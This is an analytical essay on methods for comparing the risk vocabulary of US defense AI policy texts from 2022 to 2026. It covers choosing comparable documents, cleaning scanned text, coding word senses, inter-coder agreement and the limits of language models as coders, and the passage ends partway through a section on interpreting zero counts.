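# How the risk vocabulary of US defense AI documents changed from 2022 to 2026, and what that shows

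## The documents and the four phrases

In June 2022 the US Department of Defense published an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy that it presented as "responsible AI". Officials also wrote about escalation, stability and human judgment over the use of force in other texts from those years. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the same department, told its leaders in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It is harder than this contrast suggests to tell how much the change in vocabulary reveals about what the military does.

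Some of the cautious terms were rare in AI strategies well before 2025, so their absence in 2026 may not be a big change. Some caution also returned in other forms in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new presidential memorandum promises soldiers and intelligence officers the most advanced systems "while ensuring their responsible use".

Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a "secondary Department of War designation", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Official texts now use both names, sometimes in the same sentence, so searches need to include both. In his memorandum of June 2026, for example, President Trump gives the "Secretary of War" an order about a "DOD Directive". "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

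### The four phrases

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A border clash escalates in intensity if it grows into an air campaign, and in scope if it draws in a third country. In office language, the word also means passing a problem to a superior, so a count of the word can include uses unrelated to conflict.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers, especially nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms out of fear of each other. Specialists call the first part crisis stability and the second arms-race stability. Officials use "stability" alone more loosely, including to describe a calm region or software that does not crash.

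Systems that act at machine speed raised worries on both counts. One side might let software detect incoming missiles and fire the first interceptors or counter-strikes. Within seconds, a false alarm or a deliberate deception can trigger shots that no commander intended, before anyone has checked the screen. The other side cannot tell whether the shots were ordered or caused by a malfunction, and if its own defenses also run on software, they may respond just as fast. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to strike early in a crisis, because if they wait, they could lose the forces they would need to retaliate.

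The Pentagon has written policy on the first step in that chain. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, aims in part to reduce the likelihood of "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. It lists possible causes ranging from coding errors to jamming and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals). The later steps are more speculative. No known war has begun through such a chain of automatic replies, and the worry rests on reasoning about how the systems would interact. AI researchers and international organizations have argued that weapons with little human control risk "quickly escalating wars", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But faster analysis could also warn leaders sooner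 and leave them more time to think.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This standard is weaker than it sounds to many readers. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and the standard does not require a person to approve each shot. The glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the directive sets out a review procedure for such weapons rather than banning them. A commander's judgment may therefore lie in deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

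Responsible AI is the Pentagon's label for its AI ethics principles and for the processes meant to apply them. The Secretary of Defense adopted five principles on 21 February 2020, and Directive 3000.09 reproduces them:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
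- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand how a system works, and can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses across its whole life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including oversight and real-time monitoring, and the June 2022 strategy set out how to implement them. The first principle contains the words "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so the third and fourth phrases overlap. A text can still drop either the label "responsible AI" or the idea of human judgment and keep the other.

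### Twelve texts, 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main texts by date. NSM-25 and NSPM-11 are presidential memoranda on AI in national security, issued by Joe Biden and Donald Trump respectively.

| Date | Text | Author | Audience | Length | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the 2022 Pathway) | The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council | Pentagon offices that build, buy or use AI | Dozens of pages | Weapon programs, by way of Directive 3000.09; otherwise guidance |
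| October 2022 | National Defense Strategy, with the Nuclear Posture Review | Secretary of Defense | Armed forces, Congress, allies | Dozens of pages | Nobody in law; sets Pentagon priorities |
| 25 January 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy office; approved by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks | All parts of the Pentagon | About 24 pages | All parts of the Pentagon |
| February and November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | State Department, later with endorsing states | Governments | A few pages | Nobody in law |
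| 2 November 2023 | Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy | Chief Digital and AI Office | Pentagon leaders and components | Dozens of pages | Nobody directly; guides later rules |
| October 2024 | NSM-25 and its framework | President Biden's White House | National security agencies | Dozens of pages | Those agencies, until June 2026 |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump | Executive agencies | A few pages | Executive agencies |
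| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House | Agencies, industry, the public | Dozens of pages | Nobody directly |
| Late 2025 | National Security Strategy | President Trump | Congress, agencies, allies | Dozens of pages | Nobody in law; sets government priorities |
| 9 January 2026 | 2026 AI strategy | Secretary Hegseth | Senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders, agency directors | Six pages, plus a classified annex | Its addressees |
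| January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | Secretary Hegseth's department | Armed forces, Congress, allies | Dozens of pages | Nobody in law; sets Pentagon priorities |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump | Fifteen named officials | About 2,500 words | National security agencies |

Several of these documents were issued with or shortly after related ones. The adoption strategy of November 2023 came out three days after Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, as the Department of the Air Force notes in its guide to AI policy. The 2026 AI strategy was one of three memoranda that Hegseth's department issued on the same day. The other two reorganized the Pentagon's data platform and its innovation offices, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarizes them for contractors.

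Some of the text is also secret. Hegseth's memorandum came with a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days. These annexes could contain cautious terms missing from the public pages, or incautious ones.

### What each kind of document can do

A strategy sets goals and priorities, and is usually carried out through other documents. For example, the 2023 adoption strategy required the Pentagon's components to review their policies and revise their formal rules as needed, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

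Although it is titled a "strategy", Hegseth's AI document is a signed memorandum full of orders with deadlines. Each service and command had 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up, and the acquisition chief had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In legal effect, the memorandum is closer to instructions from a superior than to the 2023 strategy, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as equivalent.

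A directive is policy that stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the Pentagon, including the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need.

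Memos rank below department instructions and directives. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of ten military AI projects in 2026, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that the six tenets of responsible AI rest on a memo and that "it's not a department instruction". Her point holds for the tenets in general. For AI in weapons, the Pathway has firmer backing because Directive 3000.09 requires consistency with both the five principles and the 2022 Pathway, and the officials who review an autonomous weapon must verify that there are plans to ensure this.

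A presidential memorandum binds the agencies that answer to the president, much as an executive order does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. Outsiders cannot enforce it in court, because its final section rules out any enforceable right against the government or its officers. The next president can revoke it unilaterally.

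Joint doctrine is the official guidance on how the armed services fight together. It is closer to actual operations than any strategy, but the public often cannot read it. Bloomberg reviewed a revision, approved in April 2026, of the doctrine that sets procedures for choosing targets. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The table therefore has no row for joint doctrine, which is a gap in any comparison of public texts.

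A statute is a law that Congress passes, and the Pentagon cannot waive or rewrite it unless the law itself allows that. Congress has legislated on the directive. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a section of the annual defense act entitled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The difference between a statute and a directive began to matter more in practice in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow AI down. Read literally, that authority could cover a directive but not a statute.

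A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments. It creates no legal duties, and no court or inspectors enforce it. The United States issued the 2023 declaration on military AI in February, and a revised version, endorsed by other states, followed in November. The declaration relies on reputation for its force, because a government that publicly breaks its word may damage its relations with allies.

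### Which texts are still in force

NSM-25 is the clearest case of repeal. Biden signed it in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives its full title, which ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". Trump rescinded it through NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after taking office. NSPM-11 also rescinded its "associated guidance", which is most naturally read as including the companion framework on governance and risk. Biden's memorandum still formally applied to Hegseth's department in January 2026, when he told it that speed wins.

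The January 2026 National Defense Strategy replaced the 2022 one. The status of the 2023 adoption strategy is less clear. It had expressly superseded the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy, according to GAO, but Hegseth neither named it in his memorandum nor cancelled it. He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to make sure that "all existing AI policy guidance" fits his directives. Older guidance can survive under such an order, with any conflicting parts removed or rewritten. The status of the 2022 Pathway is similarly unclear, but it has not disappeared from the bureaucracy. In October 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of the office that oversees responsible AI and address its staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three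 of its ten authorized posts as of February.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 appears to remain in force. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026. Executive Order 14179, the AI Action Plan, the 2025 National Security Strategy and the sitting administration's 2026 texts are all its current policy. The Political Declaration was never legally binding, so its standing depends on whether Washington still chooses to act on it.

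## Choosing texts that can fairly be compared

Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023 and apparently still applies, so analysts comparing the Biden and Trump years could count it in the earlier group or in both. If they sort texts by date of issue, the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" falls in the earlier group and seems to disappear afterwards unless a later text repeats it. If they sort by what was in force, the phrase is in both groups and nothing seems to have changed.

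The term "responsible AI" can even more easily seem to disappear when the texts compared have different subjects. The 2022 Pathway has the term in its title and was written by a council whose job was responsible AI. Almost any strategy on another subject would seem less concerned with responsibility by comparison, including strategies from the same administration. Analysts can also hide a real decline by mixing instructions with strategies. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction on software has required human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If the 2026 group included enough instructions like this, the total amount of cautious wording could hold steady even if the strategies no longer contained any.

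### What differs besides the date

A confounder is something other than the change under study that could produce the same result. The likely confounders in these texts are genre, length, audience, authority, author and purpose.

Differences in genre probably distort the comparison most. A long strategy has room to describe threats and risks before it turns to what the department should do. *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), GovWin's analysis for government contractors, points out that many strategies outline a high-level vision, while Hegseth's promotes near-term, measurable efforts. His six pages of orders have few places for a sentence about strategic stability, whoever wrote them. But Hegseth chose the format, so correcting for genre may also remove part of the change that analysts are looking for.

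Length matters most for rare terms. Suppose a 20,000-word strategy uses "strategic stability" four times, or 0.2 times per 1,000 words. At the same rate, a 2,200-word memorandum, about the length of the 2026 AI strategy, would contain the phrase 0.44 times on average. The most likely count is zero, even if concern about stability had not changed. Rates make long and short texts comparable for common words, but the absence of a rare word from a short text is not good evidence that the word has fallen out of use.

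Audience affects wording too. Officials who write for allies and rivals have a reason to mention stability, because doing so may reassure those readers. Hegseth was writing to his own subordinates. In June 2026, the White House described the same policy differently to two audiences. In a fact sheet for the public, it promised "responsible use" of AI. That phrase does not occur in NSPM-11 itself, where Trump told fifteen officials that the United States would "responsibly accelerate the use of AI". An analyst searching for the exact phrase would find it only if they had saved the fact sheet.

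A document's authority affects how long its wording lasts. Program managers and lawyers have to apply a directive, so its terms need to be fairly exact, and officials often revise it by editing the old text. New leaders are more likely to rewrite a strategy from scratch. Comparing a 2023 directive with a 2026 strategy would therefore mix change over time with the ordinary difference between rules and statements of priorities.

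Some defense AI texts come from a different branch of government. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with rules on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules emphasize human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, and that they largely follow language from two Democratic senators. The bill is evidence about Congress, so including it would distort a set of Pentagon texts. Within the executive branch, analysts should compare texts from the same office even when the officeholder changes, because the arrival of Trump's officials is one of the causes they are trying to detect.

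Purpose is the hardest factor to separate from the result. Directive 3000.09 was meant to prevent accidents, so it discusses them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement of NSM-25 by NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. If that is right, the new purpose is itself the finding, and correcting for purpose would remove it. A more practical test is whether two texts do the same job in the bureaucracy, such as telling every national security agency how to handle AI.

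### Matched pairs

The usual way to compare texts fairly is to pair each earlier text with a later one that serves the same purpose, compare the wording within each pair, and then compare the results across pairs. No pair here is perfect, but their flaws differ, so a change that appears in several pairs is harder to attribute to a flaw in any one of them.

| Earlier text | Later text | What the pair shares | What still differs |
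|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption strategy, November 2023 | 2026 AI strategy, 9 January | Department-wide direction on adopting AI | Long strategy against six pages of orders; the 2023 text also covers data and analytics; a different office issued each |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | President's AI policy for national security agencies | NSM-25 had a companion framework; NSPM-11 leaves much of the governance detail to later texts |
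| National Defense Strategy, October 2022 | National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Same series, office and main readers | The Pentagon issued the 2022 text with its Nuclear Posture Review; AI is a side topic in both |
| Directive 3000.09, November 2012 | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Same directive, genre and subject | Ten years of technology; the AI ethics principles date from 2020 |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Update that Trump ordered in June 2026 | Same directive, genre and subject | No public text of the update to compare |

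The two AI strategies match poorly because Hegseth spread his directions over three memoranda, so it would be fairer to compare the 2023 strategy with all three. His speech of 12 January and the press release, which Holland & Knight treat as part of the same package, belong in that comparison only if analysts also add speeches and releases from 2023. The Department of the Air Force still relies on the older strategy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both strategies as its authority, so a caution that Hegseth did not repeat may still guide some offices. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), like GovWin, uses a title that differs from the strategy memorandum's subject line, so a careless collector could file the same text twice.

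NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 outright, which makes the two memoranda a better match. But Trump left much of the detail to later documents. He gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and he gave intelligence and defense officials 120 days to write a joint strategy on AI risk management. That policy and strategy are closer counterparts to the Biden framework than the memorandum is. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights and civil liberties. That describes the memorandum fairly, though such instructions would normally appear in the governance policy. Other provisions are in an executive order of 2 June, which set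 up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

The main danger in comparing the National Defense Strategies is counting the nuclear review as part of the 2022 strategy when the 2026 side has no such review. Strategic stability mostly concerns nuclear weapons, so officials would be expected to discuss it in the review. Including the review could therefore produce a steep fall in uses of the term "strategic stability" that is unrelated to AI. A fair comparison would cover only the two strategies.

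The 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 allow the fairest comparison. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It already covered jamming, spoofing and decoys and defined an unintended engagement (Federation of American Scientists, *Weapons Autonomy*). Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Inside Defense). The new version kept the requirement of appropriate care and compliance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It also set up a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*) and added references to the AI ethics principles and the 2022 Pathway.

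This pair is useful as a rough baseline for how much wording shifts when the people in charge say the policy has barely changed, but it provides no evidence about 2026. The most important comparison has to wait for the update that Trump ordered. He also called for an annual review, so there may soon be several versions to distinguish.

### Missing and altered texts

The 2026 AI strategy and NSPM-11 have classified annexes that outsiders can't read. If a term is missing from the public text, analysts can't conclude that officials stopped using it.

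Two revisions of the targeting doctrine would make a good matched pair, but neither is public. According to NDTV, the April 2026 revision followed one from September 2024, under Biden. Quotations in the press can't replace a count of terms in the full texts, because reporters tend to pick the most striking lines.

A dead link can make it look as if officials withdrew a policy when they only moved or archived the file. The Department of Defense's 2023 press release *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* is still on the Pentagon's website, but a banner now labels it part of a "historical collection" and warns that links may not work. A missing page is a reason to check the official list of directives and web archives before recording a deletion.

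Even a signed text can change. In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, and a "corrected copy" dated 5 November followed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described the changes based on a copy she had seen. According to a footnote, the new version removes language about a Deputy General Counsel, a senior lawyer who was to provide legal assistance and help coordinate fielding reviews. Components must still send completed legal reviews to the Office of the General Counsel, but through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The corrected copy would therefore probably contain fewer legal terms, even though legal reviews are still part of the process. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change to Vincent.

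The correction at least appeared in a footnote. A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can have directives "quietly revised" without approval from Congress. To catch such changes, researchers can save every version under its date, so that newer files don't overwrite older ones, and compare the versions line by line.

### What AGORA can and cannot supply

AGORA, run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, is a sensible place to start collecting texts. It holds NSM-25, Directive 3000.09 and single sections of defense acts that would be tedious to find by hand. An entry such as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has a date, a summary, a link to the official source and the full text. Editors also tag themes, and this directive has tags for seven risk factors and ten governance strategies.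 Such tags can help analysts find a concern expressed in unexpected words, although a second editor had not yet checked the ones for this directive.

AGORA is less suitable for the counting itself. Its editors describe their text of the directive as an unofficial copy and warn that footnotes and tables may be missing. The notice in the counter-drone memorandum shows that a footnote can matter. The editors also left out the directive's introductory material, where Pentagon directives usually state their purpose, so a count could miss terms the drafters used to explain their concerns. The archive can't supply classified annexes or unreleased doctrine. Because it collects texts on AI governance, it may also exclude general defense and nuclear strategies, where officials often discuss escalation.

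Official documents need checking too. In one machine-readable copy of the Department of War's 2026 AI strategy, the scanning software misread the capital "I" in the heading about "Responsible AI" as a lowercase "l". An exact search for the phrase therefore finds nothing, and an analyst relying on that search would wrongly report that the phrase had been dropped.

### Whether the services belong in the corpus

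Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the Navy's own Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, which the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced on 14 July. One of the strategy's aims is to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Service texts like this one matter because they deal with who decides on risk inside a fleet, which a department-wide strategy may leave open. Work on the strategy took more than a year, so it began well before Hegseth's January memorandum and the result can't simply be a copy of his wording.

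Other service texts depend more closely on orders from above. The Army issued implementing guidance on autonomous warfare on 1 October 2026, one day after Hegseth's memorandum on the same subject, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If three services repeat a phrase from the Secretary, a pooled count records one decision four times. Adding the Navy strategy without a comparable Navy text from 2022 to 2024 would also give 2026 too much weight in the corpus. Service texts therefore belong in a separate group, which can be used to measure how far the Secretary's vocabulary spread.

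### The selection rule

Analysts should write down their rule before they count anything, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the corpus until it gives the result they expected. Anyone who followed the news in January 2026 already knows roughly what Hegseth wrote, so no rule for these texts can be fully blind. It can still limit later choices. For this comparison, a workable rule is:

1. Include texts from June 2022 to December 2026 that the president, the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or an office acting for the whole Pentagon issued. Admit the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 only as a baseline.
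2. Require AI or autonomy in weapons as the main subject, with the National Defense Strategy as the one exception.
3. Count a text toward a rise or fall only if it has a partner in the table of pairs. The 2022 Pathway, the Political Declaration and the AI Action Plan have none, so they can supply examples and context only.
4. Use the complete official text, and correct scanning errors against the page image. Leave out speeches, press releases, fact sheets and quotations in the press.
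5. Treat introductions, footnotes and annexes the same way on both sides of a pair.
6. Keep each version as a separate, dated file, and use the first signed version for the main count.
7. Analyze service texts separately, and only where the same service has a comparable earlier text.
8. List every known text that is classified, unreleased or missing, and limit any claim of absence to the texts actually searched.

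## Counting words, reading their senses and testing for chance

The AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 is short enough to count by hand, and it contains most of the problems that make word counts misleading. "Escalate" appears twice, and both times Hegseth is telling officials to take a problem to their superiors. A reader who saw only the count might think he shared the earlier worry about conflicts growing out of control.

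To avoid such mistakes, analysts clean the text, settle on a list of search terms, count them and convert the counts to rates. They then read every hit in its sentence and record what the word means there. Asking whether a difference between two texts could be due to chance makes sense only after these steps.

### Cleaning the text and fixing the list

The scanned copy of the Department of War's memorandum has many small errors besides the misread heading about "Responsible AI". The heading "Speed Wins" appears as "Speed Wi ns", so an exact search for "speed wins" finds only one of its two uses. A page number splits "escalate blockers", so a search for that phrase finds nothing. The scan also has "Al", with a lower-case L, instead of "AI" in several other places. Such errors affect bold and cautious words alike, but they distort the counts of rare terms more, because a single missed use may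 be the only one.

The remedy is to check the text against the page images, remove page numbers, rejoin broken words and log every correction. Replacing every standalone "Al" with "AI" is safe in this memorandum because it mentions nobody named Al.

Most search lists use stems, the shared beginnings of related words. The stem "escalat*" covers "escalate", "escalating" and "escalation". If a stem is too short, it catches unrelated words. A search for the letters "stab", meant to cover "stable" and "stability", also finds "establish", which occurs eleven times in the memorandum in its various forms. The stem "respons*" also catches the "responses" that AI models give to users. Exact phrases can miss relevant text. For example, "judgment by a human operator" expresses the same idea as "human judgment" but doesn't match it. The list should allow a few words in between, and both spellings of "judgment".

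Synonyms are harder to handle, because a writer can express concern about escalation using only words such as "miscalculation" or "inadvertent", and can require human judgment by asking for "human control" or a "human in the loop". A list built around "safety" and "responsible" would miss the phrase "imperfect alignment", which is the clearest acknowledgment in Hegseth's memorandum that AI systems may not do what people intend. But longer lists bring in more false hits. "Oversight" can mean supervision or a careless mistake, and two of the memorandum's three uses of "align*" simply mean "consistent with". It also helps to decide in advance how to treat "de-escalation", which names the opposite action but usually reflects the same concern.

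### The recount

The table gives a hand count of the memorandum after correcting the scanning errors. An asterisk stands for any ending.

| Search term | Hits | What the hits mean in context |
|---|---|---|
| escalat* | 2 | Both mean referring a problem to a superior |
| stabil* | 0 | |
| judgment | 0 | |
| human* | 1 | "Human flourishing", in a quotation from Executive Order 14179 |
| responsible AI | 1 | In a heading; no hits in the uncorrected scan |
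| respons* | 3 | The same heading, "be responsible for", and "responses" from AI models |
| safe* | 0 | |
| align* | 3 | One refers to the behavior of AI; two mean "consistent with" |
| risk* | 3 | Moving too slowly, imperfect alignment, and "risk tradeoffs" |
| speed | 4 | Three of the four are in one short paragraph and its heading |
| accelerat* | 24 | Nearly all urge or describe faster work on AI |

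The rate is the number of hits divided by the number of words, multiplied by 1,000. The memorandum has about 2,200 words, so "accelerat*" occurs about 11 times per 1,000 words. The exact length depends on whether the software counts "AI-enabled" as one word or two. Either choice is fine if analysts apply it to every text they compare.

Words beginning with "escalat" appear about 0.9 times per 1,000 words, but none is used in the conflict sense. "Stability" and "human judgment" do not appear in any sense. These counts establish what is in the public text, but not how surprising the absences are.

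### Reading each hit

The search for "escalate" has two hits. In the first, an office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who will either fix the problem or "escalate" it to the Deputy Secretary. In the second, the Barrier Removal Board can escalate "blockers for immediate resolution".

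Coders can assign a hit to the office sense if a request or dispute goes to a more senior person, and to the conflict sense if a conflict or the use of force grows. They also need a category for other uses, such as "escalating costs", and one for unclear cases. For example, a hypothetical rule that operators of armed drones must "follow escalation procedures" could mean calling a superior or moving from warning shots to lethal fire, and the sentence alone may not show which.

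Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 is another clear case of office language. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, every barrier to approval must have an owner, a timeline and an "escalation path". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the same requirement in plainer words. Officials must record delays or denials they can't settle quickly and raise them to higher levels.

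Less than two years earlier, the Department of Defense (2024) had instead used the word in its conflict sense, warning in a fact sheet on the same subject that increasingly capable drones risked "creating new and uncertain escalation dynamics". The fact sheet has one hit in a little over 900 words and the 2026 announcement has one in about 360, so a raw count would show the rate of "escalat*" rising from about 1.1 to 2.8 per 1,000 words. Once coders separate the senses, the conflict sense falls from one use to none. One use is far too few to show a trend, and both texts are outside the main corpus because they are publicity material. But the pair shows that the raw rate can rise while use of the conflict sense falls.

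Negation can mislead in a similar way. The stem "safe*" doesn't occur in the 2024 fact sheet but occurs five times in the much shorter 2026 announcement. Three of these are in the phrase "weapons safety", in an instruction to the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Another is in an assurance that the memorandum doesn't authorize compromises to public safety. Coders should therefore record whether the author requires, limits or denies the thing named. They need the whole sentence to do so, because the few words that many search tools display on either side of a hit are often not enough.

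"Risk" may be the most misleading word on the list to count. Vincent reports that in the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction", which makes risk an argument for going faster. In one sentence of the AI strategy, he named both the risks of moving too slowly and the risks of imperfect alignment, and ranked slowness as worse. A single count of "risk" would merge the risk of acting with the risk of waiting, but separate codes keep them distinct.

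Quoted words also need their own code. The word "human" appears only once in the AI strategy, in a sentence that Hegseth quoted from Trump's executive order, so it shows what he chose to repeat but not how he writes. "Responsible AI" appears in quotation marks after the word "Clarifying", where Hegseth names the term to change its meaning, not to endorse it.

### Agreement between coders

Coding senses takes judgment, so at least two people should do it independently, using the same written rules. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give it in this form:

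alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two coders label ten uses of "escalat*". They agree that seven concern conflict and two concern office procedure, but they split on the last one, so they disagree on 10% of the uses. Of their twenty labels, fifteen are for conflict and five are for office procedure, so two labels drawn at random from the twenty would differ about 39.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.395, or about 0.75.

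If one coder labels all ten hits as conflict and the other labels nine that way, they agree on 90% of the hits, but alpha is exactly 0 because coders who almost always choose the same label would agree that often by chance. This matters for defense texts, where one sense may dominate a document. Krippendorff's textbook recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The AI strategy has two hits for "escalat*", too few for a meaningful alpha, so it is better to print both sentences and let readers judge.

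Coders can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart made this a central warning in *Text as Data* (2013), a widely used guide to the automated analysis of political texts. They urged researchers to validate every method for each new task, because a method that works on one set of texts may fail on another. In one of their examples, ready-made lists of negative words mislead in company reports, where "cancer" may name the disease a firm treats and "crude" may refer to oil. "Escalate" causes the same problem when analysts take it from studies of war and apply it to office memoranda.

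Analysts can validate a word count by reading the hits to see how many are false, and reading passages without hits to see how many relevant sentences the search missed. People often skip the second check because it is tedious, but a claim that a concern has vanished depends on it. Analysts can read all of a six-page memorandum, or a random sample of the paragraphs without hits if the corpus is larger.

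### Language models as coders

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can now quickly label thousands of sentences by sense. Nakamura and his co-authors tested how well 13 of them do this kind of work. The models, crowd workers and the three researchers labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, all using the same written rules. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on texts that people labeled differently. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, people agreed more often with one another and with the models.

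These results suggest that many apparent errors come from unclear texts or rules. They also suggest running several models and having people review the hits on which the models differ. The evidence is limited because the tasks had only two possible labels and the researchers who designed the study did the human coding. The researchers also wrote most of the rules from descriptions in published articles, with help from a language model, although a check with three more detailed original codebooks gave similar results.

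Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined the conclusions that researchers draw from the labels and got much less reassuring results. They repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and smaller models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Error rates approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where comparisons of rare words could easily fall.

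The two findings are compatible because a model can label most sentences correctly and still distort a comparison if its errors fall mainly in one set of texts. Suppose the earlier texts contain 40 uses of "escalat*", all about conflict, and the later texts contain ten, all in the office sense. A model that labels every conflict use correctly but mistakes one office use in five for conflict is right 96% of the time, yet it counts two conflict uses in the later texts, where there are none. Orders contain more office language than strategies do, so such errors are a real risk here.

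Researchers can also abuse the method. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions. The same choices could also make the effect appear reversed for 68.3% of the hypotheses with a true effect. Careful wording of the instructions gave little protection. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

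Models may also favor answers that sound respectable, a tendency called social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that this tendency materially distorts estimates of how common something is. "Responsible", "lethality" and "dominance" all carry strong approval or disapproval, so coders should test a model on those terms before trusting it.

The twelve main texts probably contain few enough hits for two people to read them all, so models are more useful for suggesting synonyms and flagging paragraphs that a search missed. Analysts who use models for coding should record the model version and instructions before they see any results, and report every combination of the two that they tried.

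### What a zero is worth

The absence of "stability" from the AI strategy means more if the word was common before. Rounded up to 2,400 words, the memorandum is a fifth as long as an imagined 12,000-word set of earlier texts.

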